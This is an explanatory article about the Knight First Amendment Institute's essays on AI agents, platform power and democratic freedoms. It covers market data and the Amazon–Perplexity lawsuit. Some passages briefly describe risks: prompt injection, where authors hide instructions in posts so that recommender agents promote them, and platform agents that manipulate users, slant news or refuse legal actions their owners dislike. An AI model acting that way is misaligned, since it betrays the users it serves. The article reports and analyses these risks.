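# The Knight First Amendment Institute's essays on AI agents, intermediaries and democratic freedoms

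## How the essay series came about and what its terms mean

"Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms" is a research project of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The institute, named after the amendment to the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech and of the press, works through lawsuits, research and public education. Since 2024 the project has brought together philosophers, lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists to study how advanced AI might weaken or strengthen self-government. It has held a closed workshop and a public symposium, and produced about a dozen essays.

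Several of the essays concern AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A person might ask one to find a flat, sort the day's news or answer a letter from the tax office. The program then acts as an intermediary between that person and the rest of the world, and a company usually owns it. These essays examine how this affects people's freedom and the companies' power.

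### From an appointment to a series

On 2 August 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute announced that Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor at the Australian National University, would advise it for the coming academic year (*Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor*, 2024). His job was to build up "sociotechnical AI safety", a field whose researchers study AI's risks by looking at the technology together with the people and institutions around it. He thought AI's effect on democracy might "far outstrip its current contribution to misinformation and polarization", because newer systems could act in economic and political life largely on their own.

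The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Call for Abstracts Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* gave authors until 20 September 2024 to propose papers. Lazar and Katy Glenn Bass, the institute's research director, planned to choose 12 to 16 of them. The call grouped its questions into four clusters:

- **Aims:** what "safe" AI means, which democratic freedoms a society full of advanced AI should secure, and how to learn the public's own view of this.
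- **Threats:** what generative AI, autonomous agents and governments armed with AI could do to those freedoms, and how to put probabilities on the dangers.
- **Interventions:** what could help, from system design and testing to lawsuits, liability rules, journalism and the design of markets.
- **Methods:** how researchers should study all this, including criticism of AI safety as a field.

On threats, the call invited authors to argue that the worry was overblown, either because democracies adjust to new technologies or because their real problems have deeper causes. Some contributors did so. The call also raised an early form of the series' main concern about agents, that people who rely on AI assistants to sort through large amounts of misinformation may create single points of failure and control.

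The institute scheduled the workshop for 18–19 November 2024 as a private meeting where authors would discuss drafts that everyone had read beforehand. The public symposium, which Columbia's engineering school co-sponsored, followed on 10–11 April 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* event page. Sobieski (2025) listed the titles of the symposium's seven panels in a post to a civic technology mailing list. The panels covered regulation during democratic upheaval, the democratic and economic impacts of agents, the evaluation and design of safe AI, AI as an aid to democracy, the digital public sphere, freedom of expression under democratic backsliding, and the transition to "transformative" AI. The organisers built the panel on agents around the premise that large language models will change society mainly by powering software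 that acts, and much less through the text and images they produce.

The essays came out over the following year:

- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025): AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.
- Seth Lazar, *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (24 April 2025): a defence of ethical work on AI systems that do not exist yet.
- Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, *Don't Panic Yet* (2025): alarm about generative AI in elections has run ahead of the evidence.
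- Daniel Susskind, *What Will Remain for People to Do?* (mid-2025): the future of work as AI grows more productive.
- Lujain Ibrahim, Saffron Huang, Umang Bhatt and colleagues, *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (mid-2025): one-off tests of a model miss harms that build up over repeated use, such as overreliance and social manipulation.
- Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (mid-2025): a scale of agent autonomy to guide responsible deployment.
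- MH Tessler and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (mid-2025): how language models might help citizens deliberate.
- Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, *AI and Democratic Publics* (August 2025): much research on improving democracy with AI rests on unstated assumptions about how democracy works.
- Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (4 September 2025): how agents could damage or support democratic values.
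- Rachel Kim, Blaine Kuehnert, Seth Lazar and colleagues, *The AI Power Disparity Index* (between September 2025 and March 2026): a proposed measure of who holds power over whom through AI.
- Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Wang, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (16 March 2026): regulators should start from harms in the world and work back to their causes, where current practice starts from the model.
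- Henry Farrell and Cosma Rohilla Shalizi, *AI as Social Technology* (11 May 2026): language models belong in the same family as markets and bureaucracies, as means of organising relations between people.

The approximate dates come from the order of entries in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* listing, which runs from newest to oldest. Only the last essay, *AI as Social Technology*, has an uncertain place in the series, because Farrell and Shalizi thank audiences at an Italian political science meeting, New York University and the University of Florida but do not mention the Knight symposium. It probably belongs, perhaps as a late addition, since the project's page shows twelve essays and there are only eleven without it.

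Farrell and Shalizi's argument bears on the other essays. They consider it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Lazar and Cuéllar use the word "agent" throughout, but in its ordinary computer science sense, and they leave open the philosophical dispute about whether these systems strictly qualify as agents.

### What an agent is

In that sense, an agent is a computer system that can pursue a goal through a long series of actions, tracking changes in its surroundings and revising its plan as it goes. For years, the most likely way to build one seemed to be reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a program tried actions millions of times and kept those that earned rewards. Such programs often failed when the real setting differed from the simulated one. Large language models gave engineers a more adaptable starting point, because a model trained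 on a vast body of text already encodes some knowledge of what people want and how tasks usually go.

A language model alone is not an agent. It keeps no memory between calls, cannot start anything, and only returns text in answer to a prompt. Engineers turn it into a *language model agent* by surrounding it with other software, called scaffolding, and letting the model decide what happens next. Lazar and Cuéllar divide the scaffolding into three parts by function. Perceptual scaffolding brings in information, such as the user's instructions, a web page, an image or a sound file. Action scaffolding lets the model act by having another program run the code or commands it writes. Cognitive scaffolding supports the model's reasoning with memory, planning modules and checkers that test a plan for errors or rule violations.

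Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a train. The perceptual scaffolding passes the request and an image of the booking site to the model. The model outputs a command to click on a date, the browser carries it out, and a new image comes back. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. A memory file stores the price limit, and a checker may pause the process before payment until the traveller agrees.

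The traveller in this example is the *principal*, the person or group an agent acts for. The agent is an *intermediary*, a person, company or system that stands between parties and shapes what passes between them. Estate agents, newspapers and search engines are also intermediaries. An agent's principal may not be its owner. If a travel company built the agent, the company and the traveller may have different interests in which train the traveller takes. This possible conflict is the reason for Lazar and Cuéllar's warning about "universal intermediaries", agents through which all of a person's digital life would pass, and for proposals for agents that answer only to their users.

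How much an agent matters also depends on how much it can do unsupervised. Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish *task-autonomy*, the ability to complete a given task without instruction or oversight along the way, from *role-autonomy*, the ability to do a whole job as a human worker would, including deciding what needs doing. An agent that writes a report on request has task-autonomy. It would need role-autonomy to run a research department, where it would pick its own questions and drop the unpromising ones. Lazar and Cuéllar treat the difference as one of degree, and add that some human jobs require very little role-autonomy, so agents could make many workers redundant without choosing their own tasks.

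Their essay's claims are conditional on agents that perform at a competent to expert level across a wide range of tasks and have substantial task-autonomy but limited role-autonomy. In 2025 they left open whether such agents would arrive soon, since a system that succeeds in a demonstration may fail too often for serious use. As of late 2026, agents largely meet this condition, at least for software and much other computer work, so readers can test many of the essays' predictions against existing products.

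### What counts as harm to democracy

Lazar and Cuéllar wrote when democracy was in decline. By the figures they cite, 2.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people lived in democracies in 2024, compared with 3.9 billion of 7.5 billion in 2016. They think it is too narrow to ask only whether agents will push that number down further, because agents could do serious damage in a country that never stops holding elections. Some political scientists do define the health of democracy that narrowly. In their view, as long as a country holds contested elections and power changes hands peacefully, everything else is a dispute within democracy.

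They are also wary of using election results as the measure, because so many things shape a large election that it is hard to isolate the contribution of one technology. Elections are also contests, and if a tool gives one party an advantage this year, the other party will have it by the next. Radio, television and social media each raised fears of mass manipulation, yet changing people's votes has proved hard. Simon and Altay reach a compatible conclusion from the evidence, and warn that attention to elections can distract people from other harms.

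Their last reason is that many existing institutions serve their purpose badly. If a parliament already represents its citizens poorly, an AI system that leaves the parliament unchanged still leaves democracy working badly. So the authors judge agents by their effect on the values that institutions are supposed to serve, and they name two such values.

One is a proper balance of *participation and delegation*. Citizens learn from taking part in public decisions, show others that they are committed, and reduce the risk that go-betweens will water down what they want. On this view, deciding together which goals to pursue is part of what democracy is for, so a machine that delivered the right policies without involving anyone would not fully replace it. But citizens cannot decide everything, so they delegate to legislators and officials. Government needs expertise and a division of labour, and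 people reasonably differ in how much politics they want in their lives.

The other term, *democratic freedoms*, includes the liberties that make participation and delegation possible (freedom of thought, speech, association and assembly, and the right to vote and to stand for office). It also includes collective self-rule through fair elections and through institutions that carry out what voters chose. A country can meet every formal test of democracy and still fall short on collective self-rule. Lazar and Cuéllar give the example of an elected government whose budget is controlled by foreign banks. They make a similar point about people who spend much of their waking lives on platforms whose rules are written by a private company.

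This wider standard covers harms that a count of democracies would miss, but it is harder to apply. Unlike a shift in votes, a loss of self-rule has no agreed unit of measurement, and almost any concentration of private power could count as such a loss. The claims in the series about corporate power therefore need a different kind of support from claims about elections, such as evidence on who controls agents and whether users can leave them.

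### Writing about systems that do not exist yet

When the contributors began, capable AI agents were mostly still to come, and many scholars distrust ethical writing about technology that doesn't exist yet. Lazar responds to these scholars in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*. The term "anticipatory ethics" comes from the philosopher Deborah Johnson and means identifying a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design.

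Some objections are moral. One is that ethicists who assume AI will soon be very powerful repeat what AI companies tell their investors, and so lend credibility to hype. Another is that focusing on future dangers may draw attention away from people whom AI harms now. A third is that writers who dwell on the worst outcomes offer no guidance for the more likely futures in which society survives but changes a great deal. Critics said much the same about the ethics of nanotechnology in the 2000s.

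Lazar takes the epistemic objections more seriously. People who write about a new technology often infer its social effects from its properties alone, ignoring the surrounding society and the choices of its users. Writers predicted that personalised feeds would seal people inside "filter bubbles", that targeted advertising would turn them into puppets, and that synthetic content would bring down democratic institutions, but research has since found much smaller or more complicated effects.

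Lazar replies that anticipation is worthwhile when a technology is advancing fast, research can reach the public quickly, outcomes range from very good to very bad, and someone has the means to influence them. Lazar believes AI meets all four conditions but concedes that the second is contentious, since Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new technologies take a long time to spread. Lazar points out that companies that build or finance frontier AI also run the software that billions of people use, and can add a new model to it with a routine update. Both sides may be right, because an update can put an agent on people's phones in a day, while hospitals and courts may take years to reorganise their work around one.

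Lazar cites algorithmic discrimination as proof that anticipation works. Researchers warned early that machine learning could treat minorities unfairly, developers corrected some of the worst systems, and the harm so far has been smaller than the literature suggested it might be. This is plausible for the cases Lazar names, such as face recognition that worked less well for some groups. It is weaker as a general argument, because there would also be little harm if the warnings had been exaggerated from the start.

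Lazar's essay centers on a more modest way of looking ahead than forecasting how everything will turn out. The analyst takes a capability that present systems could plausibly acquire, places it in society roughly as it now stands, and asks which of its features would make particular harms or benefits more likely. For instance, agents greatly extend what their principals can do, and they are arriving in an economy that a few platform companies dominate, so they will tend to concentrate power further. Power may still not end up concentrated, because law, competition or better design could push the other way, and Lazar's aim is to find where they could.

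The method works only within what Lazar calls the *technological horizon*, the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and their own institutions. Researchers working within this range also have real systems to experiment on and real companies to influence. Beyond it, there is little reason to prefer one story over another. Lazar places language model agents well within the horizon. Lazar acknowledges that it is debatable whether AI that transforms every sector of society also falls within it, but thinks it does, because such AI will probably resemble today's models in its basic design, the same companies will probably build it, and the large structures of society are fairly stable.

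Lazar dismisses the charge of hype too quickly, arguing that a conditional claim cannot plausibly feed it. Writing about nanotechnology in 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann explained how it can. An author opens with a remote "if", and a few pages later readers are worrying about the "then" as though it were on its way. This objection has lost most of its force for task-autonomous agents, now that the "if" has largely come true. But the assumption of a stable society has not become safer, because the more agents change how people work, argue and govern, the less an analyst can treat present institutions as fixed.

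## Agents as universal intermediaries and the companies behind them

Lazar and Cuéllar's most far-reaching claim about agents concerns private power. They expect a few companies to gain more authority over people's digital lives than any social network or search engine has had. Their argument has four steps:

1. Digital platforms already govern what people do on them. The company that designs a social network or an online shop decides who sees a post, which seller appears first and who loses an account. National laws still apply, but they mostly forbid the worst conduct, so the company's own design and rules matter more from day to day.
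2. Agents will become the main way people use digital technology. Someone who now opens a map, a shop and a bank's website will ask an agent to deal with all three.
3. On the present course, most of these will be *platform agents*, which belong to companies that also run, or seek to run, a major digital platform.
4. A platform governs its users only while they are on it, but an agent that handles everything governs them everywhere. It becomes a *universal intermediary*. Its owner's power covers more of people's lives, and citizens have less collective control over the rules they live under.

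The authors see technology companies as one interest group among others, not as new feudal lords. They say states are more powerful than these companies outside the digital world, but they are concerned that more of life is moving inside it.

The first step describes the present, while the second and third are predictions. The fourth depends heavily on a single agent being a "universal" intermediary for each person. If someone uses one company's agent at work, another's for shopping and a third's for news, no single company sees or steers everything they do. Lazar and Cuéllar accept that the danger would be much smaller if people could easily switch agents and at least some providers used their power reasonably. They doubt such a market would last without deliberate support, because earlier digital markets consolidated.

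### What a repressive state could do with agents

Present AI systems mostly infer what a person wants from the behaviour of millions of others. Lazar and Cuéllar expect an agent that handles someone's mail, purchases and searches to build up a record of that person in particular, including their political allegiances. A government that could obtain this record from the company would not need to compile its own. Agents could also carry out surveillance themselves. A capable model can process text, sound and video together, and an agent built on it could then identify individuals and act against them. Lazar and Cuéllar call this a potential "perfect software Stasi", after the East German secret police.

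They also worry about agents replacing the officials who carry out a government's orders. Until now a president has had to work through people, whose own judgment could slow or stop an abuse. Agents by default carry out instructions, so if they ran much of the civil service or the army, a leader could move the whole apparatus "like an exoskeleton". Developers could train agents to refuse on grounds of conscience, but they note that this has its own risks. They also see a good use for agents, which could make the administration better at doing what voters chose and could watch for officials who favour themselves.

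The agents that Lazar and Cuéllar assume still need some human oversight, so a few people could always refuse an order, but a leader would need the loyalty of far fewer people than before. How much protection this would remove depends on how often officials have resisted unlawful orders, and Lazar and Cuéllar offer no evidence on that.

### The wage bill and five companies' revenue

Lazar and Cuéllar write that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta could easily double or triple their revenue if they built agents that could do many of the jobs people do in the United States. The five companies had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024, while US employers pay over $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries.

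Doubling it would take another $2.06 trillion, or about 16.5% of the wage bill, and tripling it would take $4.12 trillion, or about 33%. Wages are such a large pool of money that a moderate share of them would make the world's richest companies much larger, though this example does not show that the companies will get that share.

The percentages assume that an agent costs as much as the worker it replaces, although Lazar and Cuéllar expect agents to be much cheaper. If an agent cost half the worker's wage, the five companies would have to take over work that now earns a third of all US wages to double their revenue, and two-thirds to triple it. If it cost a fifth, they would need about 82% to double their revenue, and tripling it would require more paid work than exists.

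In the example, all the money also goes to these five companies, but some would actually go to other AI developers and chip makers, and some would stay with employers or reach customers as lower prices. The example is too conservative in one respect, because it compares the companies' worldwide revenue with one country's wages. Agents might also bring in money by doing work that nobody was paid to do before.

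Lazar and Cuéllar conclude that such growth "would necessarily be bad for democracy", because self-rule cannot survive special interests of that size. "Necessarily" is too strong, since taxes, competition law and limits on political spending affect how much influence a company can buy. But such laws become harder to pass against companies' wishes as the companies grow.

### Access to models and control of distribution

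Competition between sellers would limit both their prices and their power, but the essay seems inconsistent about whether it will last. Lazar and Cuéllar write that citizens could build their own agents because many companies can train frontier models, the cost of running a model is falling fast, and several manufacturers make the chips needed to run one. Yet they expect competition to fade when they discuss platform agents. Both claims can be true if the first is about access to models and the second is about distribution, meaning who gets an agent onto people's phones, makes it the default and connects it to their mail and bank accounts.

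The claim about access has held up well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. He found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September trailed the closed leader by three points and cost 60% as much.

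Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger. The best American open model comes from Amazon, one of the five companies in the revenue example. Access is wide partly because large companies choose to publish their models, which they could stop doing.

The evidence on distribution is mixed. ChatGPT's share of the market for assistants fell below half for the first time in 2026, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026). The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT held more than 50% until January but only 46.4% by the start of summer. Google's Gemini then had 27.7%, Anthropic's Claude 10.3% and every other assistant less than 5%, according to *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (Monavista Daily, 2026). With these shares, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a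 common measure of concentration that sums the squared percentage shares, is a little over 3,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

The market looks far more concentrated when measured by use instead of users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, about 81%. Sensor Tower's shares match its counts of monthly users (1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude), so a person who opens both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice, however little they use one of them. Lazar and Cuéllar care about how much of a person's activity passes through one company, and sessions are closer to measuring that. But a session may be a single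 question about a recipe, and neither count separates such questions from tasks an agent carries out for the user.

ChatGPT could have lost share without losing users, because the market grew and newcomers may have chosen other assistants. However, 24matins' *Le règne de ChatGPT commence à s'éroder* (2026) reports more switching between assistants. That is a good sign for competition, but a program that answers questions is easier to replace than one that holds years of a person's records and permissions.

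Already owning a platform has mattered less than the essay's logic suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic had no phone operating system or search engine when they launched their assistants, yet OpenAI took the lead from companies that did. But people usually choose Gemini because it works well with Google's other services, according to Monavista Daily. Mozilla, which has a stake in this as the maker of the Firefox browser, compares today's contest to the one in which a single company tried to own "the front door to the web".

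Advertising gives an agent's owner a reason to favour advertisers over users. Lazar and Cuéllar warn that if agents depend on advertising and on holding attention, they will harm public debate at least as much as today's platforms do. ChatGPT has since introduced ads, which about 17% of its active users see on average, and Monavista Daily links the ads to users' discontent. The 17% figure does not show whether advertisers affect the assistant's answers or the choices it makes for people, which would be the more serious harm.

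The distinction between access and distribution resolves most of the contradiction in the essay, but the two are connected. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects newsletter, 2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A company with a billion users would then have better training data as well as a larger audience, and control of distribution would in time make access to the best models less equal.

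### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any of this will happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, making useful products, people choosing to adopt them, and new habits slowly spreading through firms and institutions. After Edison's first central power station opened, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Software reaches people faster, but having access to a program doesn't mean using it. By one study they cite, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

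This is a strong objection to the revenue example, because companies can't collect a sixth of the wage bill until employers have rebuilt their work around agents, and safety rules slow that down further in medicine or law. It is a much weaker objection to the argument about universal intermediaries, because people can hand over their shopping and reading without waiting for any institution to change. Dividing ChatGPT's sessions in September 2026 by its monthly users in June gives about 56 sessions per user a month, or nearly two a day. The two numbers come from different firms, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many people already use ChatGPT habitually.

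Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree with Lazar and Cuéllar about the concentration of power. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline matter more than the catastrophes that dominate debates on AI safety. They imagine a single agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a huge loss of data, and conclude that the concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the data loss.

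"AI as Normal Technology" opposes trying to make AI safe by limiting who can have it. It calls this approach nonproliferation, which includes licensing developers and banning open-weight models. The essay argues that nonproliferation leaves fewer companies in the market and creates single points of failure, much as worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. It favours *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working, and recommends placing control as far downstream as possible, with the organisations and people who use AI.

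A developer might let a chatbot read a user's search history so that it can better judge whether a request is malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor give this example and count it as a form of nonproliferation, because it centralises control over safety. It would also give the company behind the agent more of the intimate knowledge that worries Lazar and Cuéllar.

In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market, citing average economic growth, US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But he argued that AI's dangers were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which explains that their arguments about jobs and misuse have separate foundations. Slow diffusion limits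 AI's effect on jobs but not its misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to reform itself. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses the usual process of making law. Nuclear controls worked to some degree because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that, because open models are only months behind closed ones, restrictions would gain only months. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict open models and even paid access to closed ones, and would end up deciding what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into better defences for hospitals,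 schools and power grids. They admit that the transition will not be smooth by default and that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work resilience requires.

Progress since 2025 has weakened parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They described the gap between agents' capability and reliability as a major barrier to useful agents, but that gap has narrowed a great deal, at least in software. According to Mozilla's report, Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that 50% is far from reliable, and that their thesis never depended on new models disappointing people, as they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The second answer protects the thesis but limits how it can be tested, since only the speed of adoption can refute it, not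 better models. The evidence Thompson cites on jobs still supports their position, but consumer use has spread faster than their historical comparisons would suggest.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting access has become stronger because open models have stayed close behind closed ones. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. But if most people still reach AI through two or three companies' apps, open models do less to spread power than Narayanan and Kapoor hope. Rules on defaults and data portability, and agents that act only on their users' behalf, would address that problem more directly.

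### Measuring who has power over whom

Market shares are a poor measure of power unless they are linked to what a company can make people do. Rachel Kim, Blaine Kuehnert, Seth Lazar and colleagues proposed the AI Power Disparity Index in September 2025 to track that link over time. They build on the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of power as a relation, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise have done. A company's power therefore differs with each government, university or customer it deals with.

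Kim and colleagues describe each relation as a six-entry vector (bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B). The table applies it to an agent's provider (A) and one of its users (B). Everything in the right-hand column, including the numbers, is invented for illustration.

| Entry | What it records | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | The model, the user's messages and purchases, a default place on the phone |
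| Means | How A uses those resources | Ranking options, setting defaults, refusing some tasks |
| Scope | The parts of B's behaviour that A can affect | Which hotel the user books, which news they read |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of each action | The chance of booking one hotel rises from 10% to 25% when the agent lists it first |
| Cost to A | What the influence costs A | Little, unless users notice and leave |
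| Cost to B | What B pays for complying or refusing | A worse hotel if they comply; a search by hand, or a new agent without their history, if they refuse |

The text defines the last entry as the cost of complying, but the diagram defines it as the cost of refusing. The cost of refusing matters more for a user who feels locked in. The index would also have a vector for the user's power over the provider. Customers can change a company's behaviour if millions of them leave together, though one leaving alone has almost no effect.

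The proposal starts with four groups: academia, civil society (which includes the general public), the technology sector and government. Kim and colleagues would settle the details with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously to reach a common judgment. In an opening round, participants would discuss what the index should capture. Organisers would then ask them which groups, indicators and data to use, summarise the answers with the level of support for each, and send the summary back for another round. The rounds would continue until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters because a charity's representative might otherwise defer to an engineer from a large AI company, and the study is about that kind of imbalance.

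The paper rejects a single score for a company's total power for two reasons. Power differs from one relation to the next, and its dimensions have no common unit, so nobody can say how much data equals the ability to pass a law. The plan is to publish a profile of each group, a set of numbers for each pair and a written report. Yet the paper calls the index a composite measure, and its authors hope it will be as influential as the Human Development Index, which owes much of its influence to being one number. The paper leaves open how far to combine the entries.

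They already judge that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, citing cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. These are trends in the sector's resources. The wide availability of models could be evidence against their judgement, since Lazar and Cuéllar treat it as a reason to expect power to spread. Measurements of degree and cost would help settle whether the sector is gaining power, but none appear to have been published by December 2026. The proposal covers only the first of the ten steps that the OECD recommends for building an index.

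## Making agents serve their users

Lazar and Cuéllar's answer to platform agents is to give citizens agents of their own. They sketch three roles for such agents.

A *cognitive prosthetic* helps a person act on their considered wishes instead of momentary urges. For someone who has resolved to stop buying things on credit, an agent could recognise a countdown timer at an online checkout as a pressure tactic and remind them of the resolution. Some prosthetics would serve a person's existing goals, and others would help the person choose their goals.

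A *shield* protects its user from companies, governments and criminals. It might look up a medicine on a pharmacy's website so that the pharmacy learns nothing about the user. It could also watch conversations with an AI companion and warn the user of manipulation.

An *advocate* speaks up for people in disputes and decisions. If a rich company brings a baseless lawsuit to exhaust a blogger, the blogger's agent could explain which papers need an answer and draft replies that give the company nothing to use against the blogger. A tenants' association without paid staff could use an agent to represent its members in a planning consultation.

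All three require detailed information about their user. A shield that reads private conversations holds the record that Lazar and Cuéllar fear a repressive state would want, so its value depends on who controls it.

### A recommender on the user's side

A social network's recommender uses records of what millions of others did to predict what each person will click on or watch, and ranks posts accordingly. In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024), Lazar and colleagues object that this rewards mass surveillance, concentrates power and treats clicks as if they showed what people value.

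They propose that each user's own agent rank content, following instructions in ordinary language. A user might ask for local news, no celebrity gossip and the best arguments against their own view of a housing bill. The agent would gather articles and posts from several sites, read them and rank them by how well they fit the request. If the result was poor, the user could say so in a sentence.

Lazar and colleagues acknowledge several technical obstacles. The agent must first find a few hundred promising items among millions, which is hard without the platform's own index. Reading each one with a language model costs much more than conventional ranking. The agent may also misjudge what its user wants, and authors can hide instructions in a post to make agents promote it (prompt injection).

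Someone also has to pay for content if agents strip out the advertising. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) suggests that agents could buy single articles, because they can make the many small decisions about price that people find tiresome. An agent could read an article before paying, decide it isn't worth the price, and provably forget it, so that the publisher loses nothing.

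Giving users better control may not make the public better informed. Lazar and Cuéllar admit that people who want a filter bubble could have an agent vet everything they see for ideological conformity. People on today's platforms still come across views they did not ask for, but an agent that follows such instructions could end that.

### What kind of intermediary an agent is

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* is a position paper from outside the Knight series, though two of its three authors also contributed to the series. Kapoor and colleagues use "agent advocate" for any agent that its user controls and that acts only in that user's interests, so the term also covers prosthetics and shields. They begin with intermediaries in general, which vary along three dimensions:

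- **Representation.** A lawyer represents one side, while a matchmaker goes back and forth between two.
- **Interests.** An intermediary may advance its principal's interests, its own or a third party's. If it serves itself, it may take a large share of the value of each deal.
- **Influence on the relationship.** A neutral intermediary passes on whatever the parties send. A *constitutive* one determines what they can do with each other at all.

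Amazon's shop stands between buyers and sellers, takes a cut, and decides how products appear and how buyers can compare them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore class it, like other large platforms, as a constitutive, self-interested intermediary. An agent advocate would instead represent its user and seek nothing for itself. But it would still be strongly constitutive, because an agent that chooses someone's news or hotel shapes what they know and do, so even a perfectly loyal agent could mislead its user badly if it had poor judgement.

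Kapoor and colleagues expect four kinds of harm from platform agents. First, an agent that has run someone's errands for years could manipulate that person in more personal ways. Second, in markets, people who leave all their bookings to a platform's agent check less for themselves and lose chances to deal directly with sellers, as when a guest who liked an Airbnb flat arranges the next stay with its owner. Third, the agent could slant its news summaries, or express approval or disapproval of its user's tastes. Fourth, the company could build its own rules into the agent, which would then refuse actions the company disliked, even legal ones.

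The prediction about markets is the best supported, since platforms already favour their own and their advertisers' products. The prediction about manipulation is less certain because earlier fears about personalised persuasion proved exaggerated.

### Models and compute that no platform owns

An advocate that runs on a closed model depends on a company that may want to become a platform itself. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a wide choice of open-weight models, including publicly funded ones. They also want affordable computing power, because they expect that capable agents will for some time need more than a personal device can supply. With both, a small developer could offer an agent that no platform could withdraw or reprogram.

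Governments could block this remedy by declining to pay for it. Model owners could also block it through their licences, and Kapoor and colleagues expect companies such as Meta and Google to forbid agents that draw revenue away from their platforms. The quality of open models is less of an obstacle, since they have stayed close behind closed ones.

Public computing could also give the state access to the intimate records that agents should shield from it, because people's agents would run on government machines. Encryption would reduce that risk, and Kapoor and colleagues envisage agents running on local hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

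### Access to platforms and the Amazon case

An agent is of little use to its user if websites block it. Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps to require platforms to provide a direct software connection for authorised agents. They also want data portability, so that users can take their records to another provider. They compare the access rule to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

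A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has tested how far existing US law protects such access. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

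On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

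The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the order on 4 August. It held that the hacking law applies to the person who accesses a computer, and that this person is the user because the assistant is only a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The Knight First Amendment Institute had filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of these laws, and in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* its attorney Jake Karr called the decision "a win for user control". On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

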